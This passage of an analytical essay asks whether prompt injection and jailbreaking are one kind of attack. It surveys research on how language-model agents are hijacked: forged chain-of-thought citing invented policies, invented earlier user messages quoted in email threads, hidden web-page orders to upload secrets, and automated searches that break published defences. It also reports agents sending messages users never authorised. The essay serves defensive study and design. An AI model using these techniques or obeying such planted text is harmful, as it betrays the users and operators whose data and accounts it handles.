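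The hard part is working out what a user has delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests together, one the user had authorised and one to message an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Nobody was attacking, and both requests came from the same colleague, so checking the sender would not have separated them.

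The definition of jailbreaking is easier to repair. An attack could count as a jailbreak whenever the agent carries out an instruction whose objective is outside O, no matter who wrote it. The encoded request would be a jailbreak whether the employee typed it or a customer emailed it. If a customer emailed it and the employee had asked only for a summary, the attack would be both a jailbreak and an injection. If the agent refused the request, the attack would be only an attempt.

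Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a larger change, which is to treat prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the theory to actions as well as information sharing, and treat the user's delegation as one of the conditions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. On their account, what matters is whether the department head really approved the refund, not whether the email contains an instruction.

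An agent often can't tell whether the user has given permission. In another of their tests, a model playing the attacker repeatedly revised emails to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send messages that the user hadn't authorised. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread, and the agent took the quotation as the user's permission. A delegation rule would fail in the same way if the agent believed the forged message.

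They conclude that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability in both, so it can't refuse more attacks without also refusing more legitimate requests. The proof doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every application. For instance, the two situations no longer look the same if the agent can confirm the approval with the department head.

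## Whether both attacks exploit the same weakness in the model

Misplaced trust and gaps in the safety rules look like different weaknesses from outside the model, but they could have a single cause inside it. If they do, there is a short argument for merging the two categories:

1. Prompt injection and jailbreaking succeed through the same failure inside the model.
2. Attacks that succeed through the same failure belong in one category.
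3. So prompt injection and jailbreaking belong in one category.

Someone could reject the second premise and instead sort attacks by the defences they need. The first premise is a factual claim, and several recent experiments provide evidence about it.

Ye and colleagues propose the most specific candidate for the shared weakness, which they call role confusion. They argue that a model identifies who wrote a piece of text mostly by its style, and largely ignores the markers that software puts around it. If a web page sounds like the user, the model treats it as having the user's authority, which makes prompt injection possible. If a user's message sounds like the model's own reasoning, the model relies on it as it would on its own conclusions and may answer a request it should refuse.

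### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

When a model follows instructions on a web page, its output doesn't show whether it mistook them for the user's or recognized their true source and followed them anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict some property from those numbers.

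Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for these probes. A user's messages carry the user's marker and also sound like a user, so a probe could learn to detect either. Instead, the researchers took passages of web text and put each one inside five different markers in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. If hₜ stands for the activations at token t, the probe's score for reasoning is

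CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ),

where CoT is short for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Userness and Toolness are the corresponding scores for the user and for tool output.

The first test used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct markers in place and 83% with every marker removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's, the reasoning's CoTness was again 85%, and its Userness was only 2%.

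They then put 200 conversations containing real users' messages inside the marker for tool output, where an injected command would arrive. If models relied on the marker, the Userness of the users' messages should have dropped to about zero. In the four open models tested, it stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so these scores alone don't explain any attack. To link the scores to the attacks, Ye and colleagues changed the scores and observed what happened to the success rate.

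### Forged reasoning in chat and in agents

Ye and colleagues' main attack is a forged passage of reasoning that cites an invented policy. They tested it as a jailbreak, with harmful requests in chat, and as an indirect prompt injection, against agents that read hostile web pages.

In the chat test, they sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models. In the agent test, a user asked an agent with command-line access to summarise a Wikipedia page and warned it not to run malicious commands from the page. The page contained a hidden order, written as if by the user, to upload a file of secrets.

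| Setting | Attack success without forged reasoning | Attack success with forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in chat | 0–4% | Over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models; 17–52% for three GPT-5 models |
| Order hidden in a web page | 0–2%, except 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. In chat, plausible excuses worked 63% of the time and absurd ones, such as the user having a lucky coin, worked 60%. Style mattered far more. The forged passages had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The rewording that cut average attack success from 61% to 10% also cut CoTness to 29%. Across 626 attempts with the original and reworded passages, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

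Small changes in wording had a large effect on the attack's success rate. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the phrase "The user", which often begins the model's reasoning, cut the rate by 19 percentage points, and rewriting the clipped, note-like grammar as ordinary sentences cut it by 35.

Rewording changes more than a probe's score, though, so models might comply with note-like text for some other reason that correlates with CoTness. A separate experiment on ordinary prompt injection helps address this because it kept the attacker's order fixed and varied only the text around it. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 wrappers for an order to upload a file, some of which stated that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the order succeeded 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Even among wrappers that claimed to come from the user, those with higher Userness succeeded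 more often.

This is good evidence that both kinds of attack work partly because models misjudge the source of text. The probes covered only four open models, but the forgery also worked on models from other developers, with success rates of 74% to 92% on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2.

Role confusion may also weaken an operator's rules even when nobody has forged anything. Earlier research found that models follow system prompts less reliably as the prompts get longer. Ye and colleagues found that the later a token came, the less the model represented it as system text, and that adding system markers made no difference.

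### Jailbreaks that forge nothing

Ye and colleagues consider only jailbreaks that impersonate a more privileged role, and they acknowledge in a footnote that chat jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection. Because the jailbreaks they chose already resembled injections, the common mechanism they found doesn't show that other jailbreaks share it.

Many jailbreaks don't involve impersonation. If a user types a forbidden request in Base64, a model that attributes the text to the user is correct about its source. Perfectly identifying who wrote each piece of text would help an agent that mistook a web page for its user, but it would not help against this jailbreak.

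Such a model arguably still gives the user too much authority, but it need not have confused the user with the maker. The probes could help settle whether particular attacks work by role confusion. If role-play jailbreaks do, the successful ones should score unusually high as system text or as the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues leave open whether other families of attack fit their account.

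### Search methods that find both attacks

Attackers can also use some of the same tools for both attacks, which might suggest a common weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but all twelve failed, most of them in over 90% of attempts.

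The study tested only one of its methods, reinforcement learning, against both jailbreak and injection defences. An attacker model proposed a text, received the target's response and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. The researchers then updated the attacker model to favour proposals that had scored well. They tested their other main automated method, a search in which a language model repeatedly altered the most promising attacks, only against injection defences. The more than 500 people in a competition also attacked only injection defences.

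| Defence | Intended to stop | Automated method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, training on attacks | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ, training to separate instructions from data | Injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Data Sentinel, a detector with a secret test phrase | Injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
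| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's task | Injection | Search | 95% or more |
| MetaSecAlign, training on attacks | Injection | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, separate filters | Injection | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard, a separate filter | Injection | Search | 71% |
| MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Injection | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

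These numbers don't show whether jailbreaks or injections are harder to stop, because the tests differed. The jailbreak tests asked for harmful content, most of the injection tests required an agent to take an action, and the StruQ test required the model only to output a fixed phrase. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another.

The shared method is also weak evidence of a shared weakness. Reinforcement learning can work on any target that gives it a useful score, and the researchers wrote a different score for each defence. For the jailbreak defences, the score combined the likelihood of a harmful reply with a classifier's judgment of harm, while for StruQ it measured only the likelihood of the target phrase. The search method was modelled on a system that has also improved algorithms for multiplying matrices, which suggests that this kind of search can succeed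 on problems that have no weakness in common.

The texts that these methods found are more informative. A successful attack on RPO presented a dangerous request as research for a spy thriller, while a successful attack on StruQ imitated a system message. The first gives the model a reason to judge the request differently, and the second misrepresents who is speaking. However, Nasr and colleagues report that the attacker model mostly impersonated system-level prompts when it faced training-based defences. Circuit Breakers is one of these defences, so role confusion may have contributed to some of the jailbreaks too.

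Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreaking methods to prompt injection. In the first, one model writes attacks and another scores them. The second, GCG, replaces individual tokens to make a chosen reply more likely. For jailbreaking, that reply is typically a general phrase of agreement, but for injection they used a statement that the agent would carry out the attacker's specific order.

GCG hijacked agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 24.1% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for the other method. Both rates are well below the success rates often reported for jailbreaks, which are 80% or higher. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of making an agent call particular tools with exactly the right inputs.

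Against GPT-5, the best attacks succeeded in under 5% of attempts, and they used different tactics from those that worked on the smaller model. Fake administrator commands mostly failed. The successful attacks disguised an order as payment details in a bill, or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. A jailbreak sent to a bare model can't use this disguise, because there is no other task it could appear to be part of. As models get better at ignoring crude commands, successful injections may look less like jailbreaks.

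Both kinds of attack transfer between models in similar ways. GCG texts written for Qwen3-4B succeeded 22–36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports evidence that a jailbreak that works reliably on one model transfers more often to models built on the same base model than to models built on a different one. This similarity is consistent with both attacks exploiting one weakness, but also with each exploiting a separate weakness that depends on how a family of models was trained.

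### The constructions attackers prefer

Personas and orders not to refuse appear in both kinds of attack, but not equally often. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 24 templates from Agent-SafetyBench, 20 of which were jailbreaks. Of these 24, 67% changed the situation in which the model judged the request, for example by giving it a persona, and 71% restricted the form of its reply. None of the 36 templates from AgentDojo, a widely used injection benchmark, did either. Of those, 94% imitated a trusted source and 89% gave the model a social reason to comply, such as a claim to be the user.

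The benchmarks' template sets are small and chosen by their authors, but entrants in the LLMail-Inject competition, who could choose their own methods, had similar preferences. In a sample of 4,000 of their templates, 76% imitated a trusted source, 12% restricted the reply, and 4% changed the situation. One exception is BrowseSafe, another injection benchmark, in which about half the templates changed the situation.

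The usual pattern is what we would expect if the two attacks exploited different weaknesses. Someone typing a jailbreak already has a user's authority and needs to get the model to misjudge the request, while someone who plants text in an email has no authority and first needs to get the model to misjudge who is asking.

Damianakis and Psounis describe six decisions that a model makes about an instruction, only one of which concerns where the text came from. They classify forged reasoning as an attack on that decision, and fictional settings and encoded text as attacks on others. They offer this as a simplified description of behaviour and did not look inside any model, so it can't refute Ye and colleagues' account. But it does suggest that a single internal failure would have to explain attacks on several different decisions.

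### Whether resistance to one attack predicts resistance to the other

If both attacks exploited the same weakness, models that resisted one should generally resist the other. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the same group of models against both in September 2025. CAISI calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking".

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading US models. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the US models. When the testers applied a well-known jailbreak to plainly harmful requests, R1-0528 answered 94% of them and the US models answered 8%.

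The jailbreak ratio is also about 12, but this match means little because the US models answered 8% of the requests, so the ratio could not have exceeded 12.5. It is more useful to know that the same model did badly on both tests, which gives the first premise some support. But a developer that invests heavily in security will probably train its models against both attacks, so comparing developers can't show whether the attacks exploit one weakness or two that the same companies neglect. CAISI's summary also gives a result for only one jailbreaking technique, and even identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

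Ye and colleagues' results are some evidence against a shared weakness. Without forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests but followed 26% of the instructions hidden in web pages. When forged reasoning was added, the GPT-5 models resisted much better than the others in chat, but the attack succeeded at least 56% of the time against every model in the agent test.

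A likely explanation is that a drug recipe is recognisably forbidden, so a model may still refuse to provide one even after mistaking forged reasoning for its own. Users often have legitimate reasons to ask for a file upload, so a model that misjudges who gave the instruction may have no other reason to refuse. Safety training can therefore stop a jailbreak but miss an injection, even when both exploit role confusion.

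Results from separate studies can't easily settle the matter, because the method of attack often makes more difference than the type. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, all from 2025, show how wide the range can be:

| Test | Type of attack | Target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and standard jailbreaks, cited or run by Ye and colleagues | Jailbreak | GPT-5 nano, mini and full | 0–4% |
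| Forged reasoning in chat, by Ye and colleagues | Jailbreak | GPT-5 nano, mini and full | 17–52% |
| One fixed template, by Nasr and colleagues | Injection | GPT-5 Mini | 0% |
| Search with up to 800 queries, by Nasr and colleagues | Injection | GPT-5 Mini | 75% |
| Attacks written and scored by models, by Hofer and colleagues | Injection | GPT-5 | 4.5–4.7% |

The GPT-5 models can look better or worse at resisting jailbreaks than injections, depending on which rows of this table are compared. The last two rows also count success differently. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken once the search finds any text that works, while Hofer and colleagues report the share of individual trials that succeed. The best attack in Hofer and colleagues' study succeeded at least once in 30% of scenarios.

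Figures from 2026 have the same problem. Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 injection attempts covers a fixed number of tries, while its concession that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks covers any attack that might ever be found. GPT-5 Mini's results in the table show how much this difference can matter. A fairer comparison would measure how much effort each attack takes. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this for jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues come close for injections. Their search needed a median of 58 queries to find a working injection against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

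Resistance also means something different in each test. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that strongly aligned open models often resisted attacks but refused more or failed silently. A model's maker wants it to refuse a jailbreak. But an agent that stops work when it meets an injection protects the user and leaves the task undone, so an attacker could still use injections to disrupt its work.

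### How much of the first premise holds

The first premise holds for some attacks. Injected commands that sound like the user and jailbreaks that imitate the model's reasoning both appear to work because the model misjudges where text came from. The evidence doesn't show the same for jailbreaks that use an encoding or a fictional setting, where the user might not be impersonating anyone.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking exploit the same weakness only if it is defined so broadly that it covers other attacks too. Nasr and colleagues rightly regard both as instances of a problem that researchers have studied for over a decade, in which someone searches for inputs that make a trained system fail. But that problem also includes subtly altering a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. Merging only these two attacks requires a cause narrower than general vulnerability to hostile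 inputs, so that it excludes the photograph, but broader than role confusion, so that it includes a request in Base64.

A more direct test would be to fix one failure and see how both attacks were affected. If developers could train a model to track the source of text reliably, the role confusion explanation predicts that injected commands and forged reasoning would mostly stop working. If encoded and fictional jailbreaks stopped working too, the case for a single weakness would be much stronger. Nasr and colleagues tested each of the twelve defences only against the kind of attack it was built to stop, so their results can't show whether a defence against one kind also helps against the other.

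## Whether the two attacks need different defences and different people to fix them

Even if prompt injection and jailbreaking had a single cause inside the model, there would be a practical argument for keeping them apart:

1. Categories of attack should tell defenders what to build and who has to build it.
2. Prompt injection and jailbreaking differ in who attacks, who suffers and who can act, so they need different defences.
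3. So they should be separate categories.

*The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* (Fogel, 2025), a post on the blog of the security company Pillar, gives the fullest version of this argument. Fogel compares jailbreaking to bypassing a login check, and prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code to a visitor's browser and the browser runs it like any other code. On this view, a jailbreak exposes a fault in the model, which its maker has to fix by further training, while an injection exposes a fault in the application, whose builders have to limit what untrusted text can influence. Fogel offers no measurements, so support for the second premise has to come from other people's tests.

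The first premise is reasonable for anyone writing a threat model, but a researcher who wants to explain the attacks might prefer to group them by cause.

### Who suffers and who can act

| | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user | An outsider who plants text |
| Usual victim | People outside the conversation | The operator | The user, and sometimes the operator |
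| Best placed to act | The model's maker | The operator, with help from the maker | The operator, or a user who chooses the agent's tools |

Someone who jailbreaks a model to get ransomware has what they wanted once the model writes it, and the victims are the people they then attack. Only the model's maker can retrain it to refuse such requests, but the operator can often prevent harm from an indirect injection without changing the model, for example by blocking an assistant from emailing new addresses.

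Sometimes only the user can act. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that many people now connect tools to their own agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They can create a dangerous combination of tools that no vendor has seen. In companies, the security team is responsible. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells such teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits, because a valid login doesn't establish which actions anyone authorised.

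Direct injection complicates this division. When a customer persuades a shop's bot to ignore its rules, the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the victim is the shop, which can defend against the attack as it can against a planted email. Sorting attacks by who attacks, who is harmed and who can fix the problem would therefore produce three categories, so the argument for two is strongest if "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind.

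### How often a defence may fail

Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says the same of 99%. Attackers can keep trying until something works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

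1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker facing a defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, and an attacker who learns from failures will generally do better.

The same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks, so it can't by itself justify a stricter standard for injection. The tolerable failure rate depends more on the harm one success can do, which ranges from trivial to disastrous in both categories. A maker can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally swears, but perhaps not one that occasionally gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Similarly, an injection that makes a shopping assistant praise a certain kettle does much less damage than one that empties a bank account.

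Repeated jailbreak attempts can be easier for a defender to notice than repeated prompt injections. A jailbreaker who tries 300 wordings on a hosted chatbot often does so from one account, where the chatbot's maker can see the pattern. An attacker who emails prompt injections to 300 people leaves one attempt in each recipient's account.

### Defences aimed at jailbreaks

Developers defend against jailbreaks mainly by training models to refuse, checking replies before the user sees them, and banning accounts. All three depend on being able to recognise a harmful request, reply or user.

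Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, describe how the checking of chatbot inputs and outputs has developed. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies both. Later researchers used dedicated classifiers for each and treated unnecessary refusals as part of the problem, since a filter that blocks too much ordinary use is impractical however well it resists attack. Newer systems read the whole exchange and check it in stages to reduce computation.

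These measures do much less for a hijacked email assistant. In Fogel's example, a stranger's email asks the assistant to include the subject lines of the user's last ten messages in the footer of its reply. No developer would train a model to refuse to quote subject lines, and a classifier that looks for dangerous content would find only ordinary phrases about meetings. The instruction is harmful only because of who gave it and who will receive the reply.

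Banning accounts is even less suitable. A ban removes a jailbreaker, at least until they open another account, but in an indirect injection the banned account would be the victim's. Bans also don't affect anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Limits on agents that read untrusted data

Since a model may follow a planted order, many security engineers prefer to limit what it can do when that happens. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for the risk of data theft. An agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything can't deliver what it finds. Communication includes less obvious routes, though, such as loading an image from a web address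 that contains the stolen data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta suggests three ways for an email assistant to comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which limits C.

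Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without B can change only systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

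The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. A developer can easily check whether an agent reads the web, but to decide whether a system "matters", they must foresee how an attacker might use it. A public comment page or a shared calendar may look unimportant until someone exploits it. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't prevent an injection from putting false information in the agent's answer.

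### CaMeL and the cost of separation

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to let an agent keep all three properties by controlling how data moves. It builds on an earlier proposal of Willison's, in which one model plans and another reads. Given the request "Find Bob's email in my last email and send him a reminder", it works as follows:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
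2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records that the address came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address isn't already trusted, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Willison's earlier design lacked the last two steps. A hostile email couldn't add a new action to the plan, but it could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's.

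Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL and several other designs on 15 open models, 13 of them small. They tested each design against 13,935 attempted injections from the AgentDojo benchmark. In Progent, the agent's model writes a policy of permitted actions. In IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model plans its tool calls before reading any results, and software enforces the plan. Before reading any results, CapLite, the researchers' own design, commits to every action that changes something. It also rejects any recipient, amount or destination that the user didn't state.

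| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but failed at more than half of the tasks that an unprotected agent could do. Some of these failures happened because the small models often couldn't write a program that would run. CapLite avoids that problem, but it has to ask the user whenever a needed address appears only in a document, and the test counted each question as a failure. Its guarantee also doesn't cover the text of messages or of the final answer, which an attacker can still influence.

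CaMeL still reduces the number of tasks an agent completes when the agent runs on a stronger model. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested agents running on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks when unprotected and 36.5% with the strictest version of CaMeL. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answers, and this may have blocked some legitimate answers.

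The same study also measured how much security the strict version adds. The unprotected agent followed only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections, so CaMeL had little to prevent. Choi and colleagues then tried 108 attacks that gave no orders and instead forged trusted details, such as an email's sender. These succeeded 49.1% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against strict CaMeL. Progent let 22.2% of them through but completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, a trade-off many operators would probably prefer. The normal version of CaMeL let 23.1% through because a bug made it lose track of which data was untrusted.

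CaMeL was also among the most secure designs in other tests. In *Ajar* (2026), with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defence's decisions, CaMeL let through 16 of 609 attacks, against 34 of 609 for an adapted Progent and 74 of 581 for Claude Code's auto mode. *Ajar* also reports that two defences with almost the same amount of unneeded privilege differed by 37 percentage points in the share of harmless tasks they stopped the agent from completing, so some of the lost usefulness comes from the particular design and not from security itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) used a single agent instead of CaMeL's two models and blocked all but one injection, but completed only about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another.

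Defences can also require much more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL raised the number of tokens the models wrote from about 13,000 to 456,000 on 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer. The protected agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain some of the increase. Wang and colleagues found that 33 of the 41 defences in their survey added computation, and that most could not handle tasks that depend on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't base that plan on a file it hasn't opened. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that most existing defences are either insecure or make agents considerably less useful.

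These designs treat the user's request as trusted. If a user asks in an odd encoding how to make a nerve agent, CaMeL has no untrusted source to track and no outgoing email to stop, so the model could explain the recipe without breaching CaMeL's security. Conversely, CapLite's limits hold whatever instructions the model follows, so they don't depend on safety training. This is the best evidence for the second premise, because the defence against one attack is irrelevant to the other.

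### Defences that work against both

Several other defences can be used against both attacks. An input classifier can look for text that tells a model to ignore its rules, whether the text comes from a user or a web page. Training a model on whose instructions take priority can also help against both. Choi and colleagues credit this kind of training for GPT-5.2's resistance to ordinary injections. However, they used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attackers have broken many defences that looked strong on fixed sets.

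Monitoring also helps against both attacks. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, Dane Stuckey said the company had prioritised systems to identify and block injection campaigns quickly. Willison approved, because a company that hosts the agent can watch for new attack patterns across all its users. The maker is well placed to act against injection too, contrary to Fogel's division of labour.

Limits on what an agent can do can also reduce the damage from some jailbreaks. An agent with no internet access can't attack an outside server, whether the instruction comes from a planted document or from the user. The limit helps only if the user can't remove it, and it doesn't stop the agent from writing an attack for the user to run elsewhere.

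Defences could also be sorted by what they check, using the security properties that Siu and colleagues proposed. A check on the source of an instruction helps against indirect injection. Direct injection and jailbreaking both violate task alignment, the requirement that an agent pursue only permitted objectives, so a check on the user's objective could catch either. This would group direct injection with jailbreaking as attacks by users, separate from attacks through data.

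Two attacks can share some defences and still need others of their own, so the overlap doesn't refute the second premise. But it does mean that an operator can't simply assign each product to one attack. Meta, for example, offers Llama Guard for harmful content and Prompt Guard for possible injections, but also recommends layers of defence in case one fails.

### Detectors with the wrong label

Fogel warns that a filter built to catch jailbreaks may miss an indirect injection, and vice versa. The reasoning is that a jailbreaker has to push against safety training, so the attack often contains signs of this, such as a role play or an order to ignore the rules, while a good injection looks like a normal part of the email or document that contains it. Fogel concedes that some jailbreaks are subtle too, and that a direct injection can look just like a jailbreak.

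In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on a mix of harmful requests, injections and harmless prompts, then tested them on three new collections. One contained harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Another mixed injections with harmless prompts that used suspicious words such as "ignore". The last was a larger, more conventional injection test. They scored the detectors by macro-F1, which averages performance on attacks and on harmless text and has a maximum of 1.

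| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections with harmless look-alikes | Conventional injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify text | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid of meaning and hand-written rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The simplest detector tested, which only counted words and pairs of words, did best at separating injections from look-alikes and worst on harmful requests. An operator who chose it for its injection score would be poorly protected against requests for weapons.

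Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, an existing product with a scanner specifically for prompt injection. It scored 0.72 on conventional injections but 0.45 on the look-alike test, in which the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 33% of the conventional injections, 21% of the harmful requests, and 0.3% of the injections in the look-alike test.

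These results support the advice to test a detector on the kind of text it will be used on, but they are weaker evidence for two categories. The ranking changed between the two injection tests as well as between injections and harmful requests. The harmful requests also aren't necessarily jailbreaks, because a person can ask for something forbidden without using any trick. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap within injection, which the single label "prompt injection" would obscure. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's filter, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 attacks with forged details.

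Willison reports that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore injection, because they regard jailbreaks that produce things like napalm recipes as the model vendor's problem. He bases this on experience rather than a survey.

### Bug bounties and EchoLeak

Google pays outsiders for reporting some prompt injections, but not for reporting jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an endless supply of them. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples of attacks that qualify, including an indirect injection that gets Google Home to unlock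 a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

Injections, like jailbreaks, can be worded in endless ways, but a company can count and fix the routes by which an injection does harm. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the data-stealing attacks in a long list of products, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Two differently worded emails that use the same route can count as one bug. A jailbreak that extracts a recipe has no such route to close, because the harm is in the reply itself.

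This probably explains why EchoLeak, the attack in which a stranger's email extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an entry (CVE-2025-32711) in the public catalogue that security teams use to track flaws in particular products. Jailbreaks usually don't get one. EchoLeak affected a named product, harmed someone other than the attacker, and relied on a path that the vendor could close. A vendor can close such a path even if the model still sometimes follows planted instructions.

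A jailbreak can have some of these features too. Anthropic's new classifier for the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 was a fairly specific fix, and the company has also offered rewards for universal jailbreaks. The new scales for rating jailbreaks may eventually help people track them in roughly the way they track software flaws.

OpenAI's rules depend more on harm than on the name of the attack. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts injections in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the hijack must work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it measures danger poorly. A hijack that works one time in ten would be ineligible, yet an attacker who emailed it to a thousand people could expect about a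 hundred successes.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the rule on jailbreaks, which excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix, and it runs private campaigns on particular dangers, including biological ones. A jailbreak that got a model to help with a pathogen could therefore earn a reward in a private campaign, while an injection that only made ChatGPT tell a joke probably would not qualify anywhere.

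## Where data ends and conversation begins inside an agent

Designs such as CaMeL treat the user's messages as trusted and what the agent reads as untrusted, so their software must separate the two. This is usually easy in a chatbot, because the user types in one box and everything else is a document. An agent also reads descriptions of its tools, reports from other agents, its own earlier reasoning, and notes it saved weeks ago. It is often unclear whether these count as conversation or outside data, and therefore whether an injection through them is "direct" or "indirect".

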